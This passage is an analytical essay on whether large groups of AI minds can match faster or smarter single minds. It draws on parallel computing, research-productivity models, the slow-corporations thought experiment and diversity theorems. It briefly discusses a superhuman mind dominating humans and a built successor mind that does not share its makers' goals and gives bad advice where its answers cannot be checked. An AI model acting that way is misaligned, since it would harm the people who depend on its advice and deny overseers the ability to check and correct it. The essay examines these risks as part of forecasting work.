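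Computer scientists believe that some problems are inherently sequential, meaning that no method can efficiently split them into parts that can be done at the same time. Adding a million numbers, by contrast, is easy to split. Half a million workers can each add one pair, a quarter of a million can then add the results in pairs, and so on. This takes 20 rounds, while one worker would have to do 999,999 additions one after another. Evaluating a network of logic gates seems to be inherently sequential. Each gate's output depends on its inputs, which in a deep network come through a long line of earlier gates. No one has found a general way to evaluate such networks in a small number of rounds with a realistic number of workers.

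This task is "P-complete", which means that a fast parallel method for it would give a fast parallel method for every problem that a single computer can solve in reasonable time. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, but no one has proved that it doesn't. "Fast" here means that the number of rounds grows far more slowly than the size of the problem, as with the 20 rounds for a million numbers. A group might still gain a lot on a P-complete problem of a given size. The theory also concerns the worst cases, and a superhuman mind may find shortcuts in the cases it meets.

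### What the fast mind would need

The schedule that let one mind imitate a thousand depended on that mind being able to think in varied ways, remember enough, run a thousand times faster and switch between tasks without any loss.

Grace acknowledges that groups often include people with different knowledge and approaches, so they can do more productive thinking than one person, but she replies that a single fast system could also use varied approaches at different times. Whether this works depends on where the variety comes from. A researcher who has spent a month on one theory of a drug's side effects will find it hard to start on another without being influenced by the first. A digital mind could return to a saved state from before that month, work along other lines and then compare the results. If the variety comes from different training, however, the fast mind has to load different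 weights for each approach. It is then several entities taking turns on one computer, by the weights test. Grace's reply would still show that the members need not work at the same time, but not that one mind can replace them.

Each new member adds memory to a group, but speeding up a mind adds none. In one year, a mind running a thousand times faster accumulates a thousand years of experience, as much as a thousand members do together. If it can retain only a hundred years' worth, it loses most of that experience. In the equal-resources comparison, the fast mind has a thousand racks too and can store the rest there, though it still has to find the right memory when it needs it. A single memory also lets the mind notice that a fact about chemistry bears on a fact about the liver without anyone sending a message.

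Making one mind faster is harder than adding members to a group. According to Grace's summary of Bostrom, digital components run ten million times as fast as neurons and communicate about two million times as fast. A mind built from these components could have a much smaller speed advantage over a human. The figures also suggest a limit on speed. A group can keep adding members for as long as it can get more chips, but more chips don't necessarily make a mind faster once each chip runs at its top speed. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, describes the same limit in AI research. More computing power allows more streams of experiments at once, but only technical advances such as faster chips shorten each stream.

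The fast mind must also be able to leave each outside task waiting while it attends to another. Suppose a thousand patients in the trial phone at once. A mind running a thousand times faster can talk to all of them at normal speed if it returns to each caller every fifth of a second and spends 0.2 milliseconds with each. If switching callers takes another 0.05 milliseconds, it can serve only 800. Returning less often would reduce the time lost to switching but leave longer silences. With slower tasks, such as exchanging letters or waiting for an experiment, switching time hardly matters.

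### The penalty for parallel research

Forecasters of automated AI research have to weigh numbers against speed, because a company can use the same chips to run many AI researchers slowly or fewer of them fast. For the effect of numbers, they often borrow from growth economics. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones, often written as

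Ȧ = L^λ × A^(1 − β).

Here A is the efficiency of AI algorithms, Ȧ is the rate at which it improves, and L is the amount of research labour at work at one time. The exponent β measures how much harder further improvements become as A rises. The exponent λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is lower, doubling them increases the rate by less, for instance because some researchers make the same discovery twice.

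Running researchers faster avoids this penalty. If every researcher and every experiment ran k times faster, progress would be k times faster, whereas having k times as many researchers speeds up progress only by a factor of k^λ. With λ at 0.7, a thousand times as many researchers make progress about 126 times faster, and with λ at 0.4, about 16 times faster. So if the cost of running a mind is proportional to its speed, a company with a fixed budget does best with the fewest and fastest minds it can run, for any λ below 1. Experiments weaken this conclusion, since they do not automatically speed up when researchers do.

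Growth data are not enough to determine λ separately from β. Cunningham and colleagues show that on a path of steady growth, the overall return to research equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. In Jones's formula, that return is λ/β. Setting both λ and β to 1 therefore fits the same history as setting both to 0.4. But fifty times as many researchers would make progress fifty times faster in the first case and only about five times faster in the second.

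Present AI agents already duplicate one another's work. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a run in which four agents rewrote a software library in assembly language, a low-level programming language, and shared a log of their attempts. Two of them started from the same version and independently chose to add the same feature. They submitted nearly identical changes two minutes apart and received the same score. The second agent had read the log only at the start of its session, before the first had submitted. Both later noticed the duplication, but another one still followed. A single agent working twice as fast would have had no reason to write the feature again.

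Better organisation reduces the penalty in at least some tasks. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), groups of AI research agents tried to speed up kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips. Agents that shared their experience and took specialised roles produced kernels with 1.9% to 27.5% less delay than agents that explored independently. They also did better than agents that only shared experience, in all seven combinations of task and model that allowed a comparison. These results suggest that λ depends partly on how a group works, so estimates from human research may not carry over to AI. However, the results only compare ways of running a group, so they don't show how one faster agent would have done.

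Trammell objects that the formula, with a constant λ, would let enough researchers make progress arbitrarily fast, however small λ is. He gives the example of doubling the productivity of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do this in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of finding, building and testing improvements. He proposes that useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the "parallelization technology" for dividing and combining their work, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Copies of an AI may bring a large one-off gain, since they can start with the same memories and need no training, but there would still be a limit at any given time.

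Trammell's ceiling resembles Amdahl's, except that it can rise as the technology improves. The usual forecasts hold if it rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, but if it rises more slowly, progress may accelerate less than forecast or not at all. He notes that there has been little research on which case is realistic. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed period to see at what size extra agents stop helping.

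### Slow corporations

In 2025, Greenblatt and Lifland proposed a thought experiment about how much a fast AI workforce would accelerate AI research. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* compares three imaginary companies that use the same total amount of computing on Nvidia H100 chips.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
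| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median of a leading AI company | Similar to leading AI companies after rapid hiring | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp is an imagined company with 200,000 AI researchers who think fifty times faster than people. Greenblatt and Lifland argue that it should progress much faster than NormalCorp, even though it has no more computing power for experiments. If computing power were what limits progress, SlowCorp should not be far behind NormalCorp, which they find implausible. They guess that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's total progress in at most about a tenth of its year. By symmetry, AutomatedCorp should progress at least about ten times faster than NormalCorp, and their best guess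 is twenty times.

Speed accounts for most of the effect in this scenario. SlowCorp has 800 people, NormalCorp has 4,000 and AutomatedCorp has 200,000. The first increase in staff roughly corresponds to a λ of 0.7 and the second to a λ of 0.3, so each adds about as much as a threefold increase in speed. According to a comment on the post, a λ of 0.4 is about the harshest penalty in the literature. Even at that value, having fifty times the staff would be worth about a fivefold increase in speed.

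By the scenario's computing figures, a fifth of NormalCorp's chips, or 2 million, could run either 10 million AI researchers at human speed or 200,000 at fifty times that speed. With a λ of 0.4 and no other bottleneck, the 200,000 would make progress about ten times faster than the 10 million. Using all 2 million chips for one researcher would mean running it at ten million times human speed. By Sandberg's estimate, its hardware would have to fit within three metres to avoid delays, which leaves about seven cubic centimetres for each chip, including cooling. So even a forecast that relies mostly on speed involves a large group.

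Greenblatt and Lifland consider several reasons why the two steps might not be symmetrical. One is that losing researchers might hurt a company more than gaining them would help, just as a wheat farmer who lost 99% of the water would lose most of the crop but would gain little from a hundred times the usual amount. They doubt that this matters much, because computing power for AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in roughly the twelve years before 2025 and remained useful.

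One commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* objects that SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher, while today's methods suit a very different ratio. A company that had always worked under SlowCorp's limits would have automated far more of its experimentation. SlowCorp might therefore do badly mainly because the change is sudden, and its failure would be weaker evidence about AutomatedCorp. Another commenter suggests that progress depends on experiments near the scale of the largest models, and faster researchers cannot run more of those on the same chips. One reply is that the researchers could aim for a smaller model and run many experiments near its scale, though they would lose perhaps four years of algorithmic progress. A third commenter worries that a thousand research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times, and expects a tenfold speed-up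 instead of a twentyfold one.

The objection about sudden change seems the most serious, because the argument by symmetry depends on the two steps being alike. All of these speed-ups are also guesses. Because AutomatedCorp's researchers are faster, more numerous and better, the thought experiment cannot separate the effect of their numbers from that of their speed. Comparing 10 million slow researchers with 200,000 fast ones of equal quality would separate the two more directly.

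### Which differences in kind remain

Grace's argument rules out one way a group could differ in kind from a single mind. If there is a mind n times as fast as each of a group's n members, and it has enough memory and loses little time switching between tasks, then the group cannot meet any deadline for thinking that the single mind would miss. This holds even for work that divides perfectly, the kind that suits a group best.

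If no such mind exists, a group and a single mind still differ in the deadline sense. Suppose the best chips allow a mind to run at most a thousand times faster than the minds in the medicine example, and the list contains a billion candidates instead of a million. At top speed, one mind would need 114 years to examine the list, and a thousand minds would need 42 days. A single mind could match the group if its parts examined a thousand candidates at once, but it would then be relying on dividing the work, as the group does, rather than on speed.

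The argument does not apply to actions that require more than one party, such as the independent safety review, because a faster mind is still one party.

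## Whether more minds can make up for less able ones

The comparison of numbers with speed assumed that the fast mind and the group's members think equally well. But a single mind may also think better than any member of the group, as Einstein does in AISafety.info's example of the ten thousand average physicists. General relativity explained gravity as the curving of space and time instead of as a force. If that step was too large for one average physicist, ten thousand of them may not have managed it either.

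If the example is right, a thousand superhuman minds might likewise fail at something that one smarter mind could do. But if enough modest minds can replace an exceptional one, a large group could do what people usually expect only from a mind far more able than any of the group's members.

### Brains and populations

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) examines how much extra thinking power achieves. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but he doubts that size explains much of the difference in ability. If enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, had been enough to produce humans, evolution would probably have done so much sooner, because strong selection can change an organ's size quickly. He credits most of the gap to better algorithms, meaning the ways neurons process information.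 The mathematician John von Neumann had a brain of roughly ordinary size, yet his scientific output was far more than twice that of the average person of his time.

Yudkowsky infers from human evolution that better algorithms made additional brain tissue more valuable. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation let it do the same thinking with 19%. If extra thinking were of little benefit, evolution should then have shrunk the brain and used the saved energy elsewhere, for example in the immune system. Instead, brains grew as their algorithms improved. This is evidence about adding tissue to one brain, which is different from adding brains.

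His evidence about populations comes from the history of science. He sees no more relative change between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, despite a vast increase in the number of scientists, and concludes that an extra decade is worth much more than extra people. He admits that he knows most of these fields only from a distance.

One possible explanation is that problems became harder about as fast as fields added scientists, in which case progress would have slowed without the added scientists. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Discoveries may also depend on earlier ones, so extra people have to wait for those.

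Yudkowsky finds it more plausible that human institutions waste people. Established scientists may impede new ideas until they retire, and universities may have a method for producing PhDs but not for producing good scientists. People also have to communicate through speech and spend years in school learning what others already know.

These last explanations would not apply to AI systems that can copy skills and share thoughts directly. He estimates that humanity's brains together perform about 10^26 operations per second, and suggests that the same computing power could at least support seven billion telepathic von Neumanns, who would achieve far more than present civilisation does. His low opinion of large groups therefore applies mostly to groups of humans. However, since every member of this imagined group is a von Neumann, the example shows what numbers might add to exceptional ability,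 but not whether seven billion telepathic people of average ability could match even one von Neumann.

In *AGIs as collectives*, Richard Ngo claims that a human with a brain twice as large would be much more intelligent than two ordinary humans working together. He argues that evolution shaped the parts of a brain to work with one another, while two people have to rely on language and agreed working habits. Nobody has tested this, and the closest human data are weak. According to Yudkowsky, brain size correlates with measured IQ at only about 0.3, and childhood nutrition or disease could account for some of that. A doubled brain would also need algorithms that make use of the extra tissue.

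Ngo's claim matters for the equal-resources comparison in AI because a developer with twice the hardware can either run a second copy of a model or train a larger one. A second copy gets more work done, but as Genewein and colleagues note, running more instances does not make any individual model more intelligent.

As Ngo notes, a group can redesign how its members work together. Better rules can make their intellectual work easier, as when a well-structured debate makes it easier to judge who is right. Humans have found it much easier to improve how they cooperate than to improve their brains, so the two collaborators might start far behind the doubled brain and catch up over time. This advantage may be smaller among digital minds because, as a commenter on *AGIs as collectives* points out, many of the things that make human brains hard to modify do not apply to software.

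### How human power looks to chimpanzees

The opposing case starts from the fact that humans control the future of chimpanzees, not the other way around. In Ngo's account, no single human was ever intelligent enough to take over the world, but millions of humans threatened chimpanzees by passing on what they learned until humanity as a whole was far more intelligent than any of its members.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich similarly argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that our species is dominant mainly because of cultural learning, through which people inherit tools, techniques and customs that no individual could have invented in a lifetime. The AI researcher François Chollet applied the idea to AI in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, arguing that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in civilisation, and that a single brain can't design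 something more intelligent than itself. On this view, Einstein is a poor example of what one mind can do alone. Genewein and colleagues remark that he could not have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm, hunt or gather his own food, even with all the relevant scientific texts at hand.

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated online whether generally intelligent AIs would be able to improve their own abilities very quickly. Yudkowsky later summarised what he took to be roughly Hanson's view, though Hanson had not confirmed the summary. In this summary, no single agent contributes more than a tiny fraction of the progress in computer science, and this would still be true if some of the agents were AIs of human ability. An AI working on itself would therefore contribute little compared with an economy of more than seven billion people, and AI would improve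 mainly through the economy's combined efforts.

Yudkowsky answers that people gained a great deal from agriculture, science and computers but could never reinvest those gains in larger brains or faster neurons. An AI could use its gains to improve its own mind. If he is right, we can learn little from the record of human economies about minds that can rebuild themselves.

He also used chimpanzees in his reply to Chollet, but to support the opposite conclusion. Humans are like chimpanzees but substantially smarter, and they dominate chimpanzees completely, so a mind smarter than humans might dominate humans. The comparison also raises a difficulty for Chollet's claim about civilisation, because chimpanzees living in a city cannot use its libraries and laboratories. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* calls the analogy compelling but objects that it is a sample of one.

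In that one case, humans also differ from chimpanzees in two ways. They think better, and they are more numerous and better at sharing what they know. Yudkowsky accepts that the more of the difference one attributes to population or writing, the less one can attribute to better brains, but he does not think the two contributions can be neatly separated. Chimpanzees given a device for transferring skills directly from brain to brain would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years. But no human brain working alone discovered electricity and learned to use it. The moon landing needed both kinds of advantage, so either side can use it as an example.

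The cultural account also allows for a limit on what numbers can add. The ability to pass on knowledge may be a threshold that a species crosses only once. Yudkowsky imagines a thousand beings that share 1% of their thinking and outdo a hundred million that share nothing. Even if they did, a thousand beings with perfect sharing might not outdo a hundred million that share 1%, because the first 1% may have brought most of the benefit. In that case, telepathy would give AIs little advantage over people who talk and write.

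He offers the printing press as a counterexample. It only improved on existing ways of sharing knowledge, yet the industrial revolution that followed seems to have brought much larger returns than speech or writing did. The industrial revolution came centuries after the press and had other causes, so the example is limited evidence. Still, there is no obvious reason why a species as young as ours would already have had most of the gains that sharing knowledge can bring.

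### Repeated attempts

The physicists example combines two possibilities that have different consequences. An average physicist may have had a tiny chance of finding general relativity, or no chance at all. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. An attempt then fails with probability 1 − p, and N independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

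If each physicist independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of ten thousand succeeds is about 63%. If each has no chance, the group's chance is also zero, however many physicists it has.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts | 1,000,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
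| 1 in 100 million | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As long as each member's chance of success, p, is above zero, ability and numbers can substitute for each other. A hundred physicists who each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem do about as well as one who has a 1 in 100 chance. But the number of members needed rises quickly with difficulty. If each step up in difficulty divides p by ten, the group must be ten times as large.

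Yudkowsky describes a similar pattern in chess programs, where multiplying a program's computing power by a fixed factor adds a roughly fixed amount to its rating. Better methods can raise the rating just as much without extra hardware. Deep Blue ran at 11.8 billion operations per second when it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Rybka 3.0 later ran at 2.8 billion and played far better than Kasparov.

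A very small p is difficult to tell from zero. If p is 1 in 10,000, a thousand attempts will all fail about 90% of the time, so a thousand failures are weak evidence that the task is impossible. This uncertainty also affects what to expect from a group. Suppose there are two equally likely cases: either every physicist has a 2 in 10,000 chance of success, or every physicist has none. A physicist picked at random still has a chance of 1 in 10,000 on average, as before. But the ten thousand together now succeed only about 43% of the time, and no group, however large, can do better than 50%.

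The formula also treats each attempt as separate and complete. Suppose that general relativity required four ideas, each building on the one before, and that each physicist has a 1 in 10 chance of finding each idea. Someone working alone again has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding all four. If fifty physicists work alone, the chance that any of them succeeds is about 0.5%. If they meet after each stage and share the right idea, the chance rises to about 98%, because only one of them has to find each idea. In this example, fifty physicists who share their progress are much more likely to succeed than ten thousand who don't. This is the strongest reason to doubt the claim about average physicists, who were supposed to be collaborating. It doesn't apply if one of the ideas was beyond all of them, or if the theory came as a single insight that couldn't be reached in stages.

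#### Recognising a success

The formula gives the chance that someone in the group has the right answer, but the group can use that answer only if it can tell which one is right. Suppose ten thousand physicists each submit a theory and exactly one is correct. A reviewer always accepts the correct theory but also accepts 1% of the wrong ones. About 100 wrong theories pass along with the right one, so a theory picked at random from those accepted has only about a 1 in 101 chance of being right. To do better than even odds, the reviewer would have to accept fewer than one wrong theory in 10,000. Larger groups produce more wrong answers, so they need stricter reviewers.

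Physicists had a good test for general relativity. The theory explained a known deviation in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not, and a physicist who could never have invented the theory could follow that comparison. Mathematics offers even better tests. Genewein and colleagues mention that OpenAI used AI to generate hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many of them formalised in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. A group with such a checker can make a million bad attempts, because the checker will reject them. Nothing comparable exists for judging a political strategy or a safety plan, so a group may produce the right answer and not notice.

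A laboratory test can show whether a molecule blocks its target, so a group looking for a medicine can search a million candidates without understanding why the best one works. A claim that the medicine will be harmless over thirty years is much harder to check. More minds would produce more arguments for and against the claim, but the group might be no better at telling which are sound.

### Millions of human-level systems

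Genewein and colleagues count millions or billions of fast human-level systems as a step change to superintelligence because of their number and speed alone. Each system would be only about as capable as the median person on most cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues suggest the main uncertainty is whether computing power can keep growing for long enough.

They estimate that effective computing power, which counts gains in efficiency as well as in hardware, has been growing about tenfold a year. Another decade at that rate would multiply it by ten billion. That would be enough to run ten billion AI instances, more than there are people, for each one that can run today.

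Such a group would easily meet their standard for ASI in the amount of thinking it does. A million systems running at a hundred times human speed do 100 million years of human-speed thinking in a year, more than 300 times what 30,000 experts do in a decade.

But the standard compares them with experts, and each system is only as capable as the median person. The argument therefore depends on substituting more minds for abler ones, which the physicists example calls into question. Study could close part of the gap. A system running at a hundred times human speed could spend fifty subjective years on physics in six months, and its developers could then copy it a million times. Copying would spread the best learner's skill, but it would not give the group an ability that none of its members could learn. ASI has to be superhuman in virtually every field, including those where median ability may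 not be enough after any amount of study.

The same report describes a possible obstacle of this kind, which it calls the abstraction barrier. AI systems learn mostly from human concepts and may be unable to form fundamentally new ones. Genewein and colleagues imagine a current model trained on as much data as today, but with no science from Newton onward. They think it highly improbable that the model would reason its way to general relativity, since it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. They add that even if this barrier kept each AI near human level, a group of them might still become superintelligent.

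Whether more minds can make up for less able ones depends on whether the barrier makes new concepts rare or impossible for each member to form. If they are only rare, a large group will eventually produce some, and its members can build on them. If they are impossible, the group will fail at every task that requires one, although it could still outperform human organisations at everything else. History gives some support to the first possibility, because human groups got from Newton's physics to Einstein's in about two centuries. But humans could experiment and form concepts from what they saw, which a trained model cannot do if the barrier exists.

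Such a group could have enormous social effects even if it never had an idea that humans couldn't have. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI that speeds up research could bring a century of technological progress within a few years. For people who had to respond to new weapons arriving at that pace, the change would be a difference in kind in the deadline sense. This supports the claim of a step change for society, but it doesn't show that many human-level minds can replace a smarter one at every task.

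### When every member is already superhuman

Superhuman minds would have what the average physicists lacked, but there may be problems that they cannot solve and a still smarter mind could. The question of whether more minds can make up for less able ones therefore applies to them too.

The answer depends partly on whether general intelligence has a ceiling. In his novel *Schild's Ladder*, Greg Egan imagines a theorem that any mind at the human level can think about anything thinkable. If this were true, p would never be exactly zero for a superhuman mind, and a large enough group could solve any solvable problem whose solution it could recognise. Yudkowsky is sceptical, noting that chimpanzees cannot represent the number thirty-seven and that some people probably cannot understand linear algebra. He concedes that human concepts seem sufficient to grasp every future technology people can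 now imagine. This is weak evidence, since people are unlikely to imagine a technology that requires concepts they cannot form.

Superhuman minds might also be able to redesign how they represent a problem when their existing representations fail. Yudkowsky considers this a plausible further threshold that humans have not crossed. This ability would make p zero less often, but it would help a single mind as well as a group.

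A group that can't match a smarter mind's understanding may still match some of its results. Suppose a disease depends on a mechanism too complex for any member of the group to grasp. The group could test a million molecules and find one that works, while the smarter mind would work out the right molecule from the mechanism. Both can then make the medicine. But when a related disease appears, the group has to start testing again, whereas the smarter mind can apply what it learned from the first.

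#### Building the smarter mind

The group's other option is to build the smarter mind, which would bring its abilities within the group's indirect reach. Whether it can do so depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who takes the key issue to be whether an increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Let the first improvement be 1 unit and let each later one be k times the one before. If k is below 1, the total is

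1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k).

The improvements add up to 2 units if k is 0.5 and 10 units if k is 0.9, so a smarter mind 5 units away can be reached only with the higher value. If k is 1 or more, the total has no limit in this simple model.

Yudkowsky takes k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. In the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, k depended on how many layers of bricks it had. Enrico Fermi had calculated that the reaction would begin to sustain itself between layers 56 and 57, although the bricks in layer 57 were much like those below. Yudkowsky says he isn't arguing by analogy, but he thinks it possible that an AI design could cross a similar threshold just by running on far more computing power. He sees very little way to estimate how likely this is.

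If adding members to a group could also push k above 1, a group could achieve something that a slightly smaller one could not, just because it had more members. This would be the most striking way for a group to differ in kind from its members. But one mind with enough time could do all the members' research in turn, so the difference would still depend on a deadline or a rival who might finish first. Adding members might instead help very little. In a pessimistic scenario that Yudkowsky describes, millions of von Neumanns accomplish only logarithmically more than one. If output grew with the logarithm of group size, going from a thousand minds to a million would only double it.

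The group would also have to recognise that it had succeeded. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program for chess, shogi and Go, shows how a weaker player can produce a stronger one. A neural network guides a search through possible moves, the search finds better moves than the network would have chosen alone, and training on those moves improves the network. The program reached superhuman play by repeating this process. The rules of the game determine who has won, so the program never needed a better player to judge it.

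General intelligence has no such score. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem, and warn that self-improvement could stall or degenerate if good feedback does not keep pace. The group also needs feedback on whether the new mind is safe and has the intended goals. A smarter mind that did not share the group's goals would not extend what the group can do, and might reduce it. The group could test a candidate on problems that the group cannot solve but whose answers it can check, such as difficult proofs. However, a mind that passed could still give bad advice on questions that the group has no way to check.

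## What specialisation, diversity and checking add when every member is superhuman

Human groups do better than their members for at least five reasons. One is that members can check one another's work, and people who can't judge an expert's advice often ask a second expert. The others are that a person can attend to only one thing at a time, learns only a small part of what humanity knows, works for only a few decades, and tends to approach a problem from one point of view. Superhuman minds that had vast memories and could be copied at will would have only some of these limits.

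Genewein and colleagues name two main factors behind the collective intelligence of human organisations. Working in parallel gets round the limits on what one person can take in and think about. Diversity, which comes from specialisation, allows combinations of skills that a group of identical people could not produce. A fast enough mind can make up for not working in parallel by switching between tasks, but it is less obvious that speed can substitute for diversity.

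### Knowledge and lifespan

A short working life is the easiest limit to remove. A digital mind could work on one project for a century, or pass its entire memory to a copy. But if retiring scientists make room for new ideas, minds that never retire would need another way to drop old ones.

Limited knowledge is a bigger obstacle for people. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2008) starts from the fact that an education, unlike a machine, can't easily be transferred to someone else. Everyone is born knowing very little and learns at a limited rate. As knowledge accumulates, each generation of inventors has to study longer or specialise more narrowly, and narrow specialists have to work in teams. For example, Ted Hoff had the idea for the microprocessor and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn the design into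 a working chip. Federico Faggin may have been the only person in the world who did.

Jones looked for this pattern in US patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Inventors' average age at their first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade, and inventors working alone became less likely to switch fields between patents. Specialisation and teamwork were greater in fields that built on more earlier work, but the age at first patent was about the same in every field, so inventors in those fields seem to specialise more instead of studying for longer. The age data are the weakest evidence, because Jones could find birth dates for only about a quarter of the inventors he searched for, and those inventors were not a random sample.

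The burden of knowledge could also help explain why a vast increase in the number of scientists did not visibly speed up progress. If each new scientist has to learn more before contributing, and contributes to a narrower area, a field needs more people to keep progressing at the same rate.

This explanation would mostly not apply to digital minds, since developers could copy a trained specialist. Instances of the same model can also pool what they learn by averaging the changes to their weights. A digital Hoff who needed Faggin's skills could start a copy of Faggin the same day, or perhaps learn from Faggin's records.

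Genewein and colleagues caution, however, that observing another agent's experience may not be enough to learn how to make decisions. A trial designer's log records what happened after the designer's choices, but not what would have happened after other choices. Specialists may also remain useful because small models are cheaper to run. But one mind with the group's hardware could also include specialised parts, so this saving alone does not favour several minds.

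Specialisation in today's groups of AI agents is often superficial. Genewein and colleagues note that the specialists are often one general model with different instructions, and that the gains often come from working in parallel. They consider it an open question whether near-identical models can match the combinations of skills that diverse human groups achieve. Sharing knowledge might make this harder, because members that share everything they learn may all overlook the same things.

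### The case for diverse groups

The philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, argue that deep intellectual breakthroughs will come from diverse groups of AI agents, not from a single superintelligent one. They describe three benefits of diversity:

- A diverse group explores more possible solutions. Rosalind Franklin's X-ray images revealed constraints on the structure of DNA, and James Watson and Francis Crick used different theoretical tools to turn them into the double helix.
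- It keeps unpopular ideas alive for longer. Most researchers came to blame stomach acid for peptic ulcers, and an influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria. A few people kept working on the bacterial hypothesis, and decisive evidence for it appeared in the 1980s.
- Some members can take risks while others are cautious. The Wright brothers pursued powered flight when most experts thought it hopeless, and the rest of the scientific community lost little by letting them try.

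Singer and Garzino Demo say that none of this depends on human psychology. Hard problems have many promising approaches that lead nowhere, and models with different training may not get stuck on the same ones.

The historical examples don't settle whether a superhuman mind would need other minds. A human scientist has only one career and can rarely devote it to a hypothesis that is probably wrong. A single mind running on a thousand racks could assign fifty of them to the hypothesis that bacteria cause ulcers, even while believing that stomach acid does. It could also produce bold ideas on some racks and check them cautiously on others. But it may be unable to think of a hypothesis that its training has led it to overlook. The argument for several minds therefore depends on whether one mind can contain the differences in thinking that matter.

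Singer and Garzino Demo describe three ways to make AI agents differ. Developers can add randomness to a model's choice of words, give copies of the model different roles, such as economist and political theorist, or use models with different training data or architectures. The first two need only one set of weights. They think role-playing copies can bring the benefits of diversity, so one model could get some of those benefits on its own. But they also warn that a model criticising its own work is likely to miss whatever its training data left out. If the data never covered a particular chemical interaction, for example, copies assigned to criticise the work would lack that information too. Their case for several minds is therefore strongest for models that differ in training or architecture.

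Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, three researchers at Google, also expect intelligence to grow through societies of agents (*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, 2026). They point out that researchers have studied human teams for a century, including their size, hierarchy, roles and ways of handling conflict, but have applied almost none of this to AI reasoning. They propose systems with built-in devil's advocates, in which several discussions run in parallel, split and merge.

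However, some of their evidence concerns single models. They found earlier that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out something like a debate between perspectives that question and correct one another. Prompting and strengthening this behaviour showed that it contributed to the models' accuracy on hard problems. Models also develop it when their training rewards only correct answers. This supports the view that debate improves reasoning, but it doesn't show that debate requires several minds, since one model can hold the debate alone.

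They also describe a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the system did for the economy as a whole. In that sense, the system was more intelligent than the scribe. A superhuman scribe might have understood all of it, so the example doesn't show what organisation would add to superhuman minds.

### The Hong–Page theorem

Singer and Garzino Demo also appeal to a mathematical result. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, model a problem as a landscape in which higher points are better answers. A problem solver starts at some point and follows its own method until it can get no higher. The theorem assumes that:

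- every solver sometimes stops before reaching the highest point
- at every lower point, at least one solver in the pool can find an improvement
- one solver is better on average than any other
- a second copy of a solver achieves nothing that the first one did not.

Under these assumptions, a large enough group drawn at random from the pool will outperform a group of the same size made up of the best solvers from a larger draw, a result Page summarises as "diversity trumps ability".

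In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. She also found that it is false as written, because it fails when different points can have the same height. She illustrated the corrected proof with six solvers, one for each face of a die. Rolling the die 50 times gives a random group that almost certainly includes all six. Rolling it 10,000 times and keeping the best 50 almost certainly gives 50 copies of the best solver. A group with all six always reaches the top, because by assumption at least one of them can improve on any lower point. The 50 copies do no better than one solver, which by assumption sometimes gets stuck.

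Thompson objects that an employer choosing staff cannot hire 50 copies of one applicant. An AI company can, so a comparison with a group of copies is less artificial for AI than for people. The assumption that copies add nothing is still too strong, because ten copies of a capable model can agree to paint different walls of a house, whereas ten copies of a simple algorithm might, in Thompson's example, all paint the same one.

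Hong and Page also ran a simulation, and Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated it in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). The landscape was a ring of 2,000 points with random heights from 1 to 100. Each solver had three step sizes between 1 and 12, and it moved whenever one of its steps led to a higher point. In a group, the solvers took turns, each starting where the last one had stopped. Nine random solvers reached an average height of 94.82, while the nine best reached 92.53. The random group won in 97.6% of 1,000 runs. The best solvers had similar step sizes, so when one got stuck, the others often did too.

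Thompson attributes the random group's success to randomness, not diversity. In her simulations, the groups most diverse by Hong and Page's measure did worse than typical random groups. Grim and colleagues disagree, because in their tests groups that covered as many different step sizes as possible did better than random ones.

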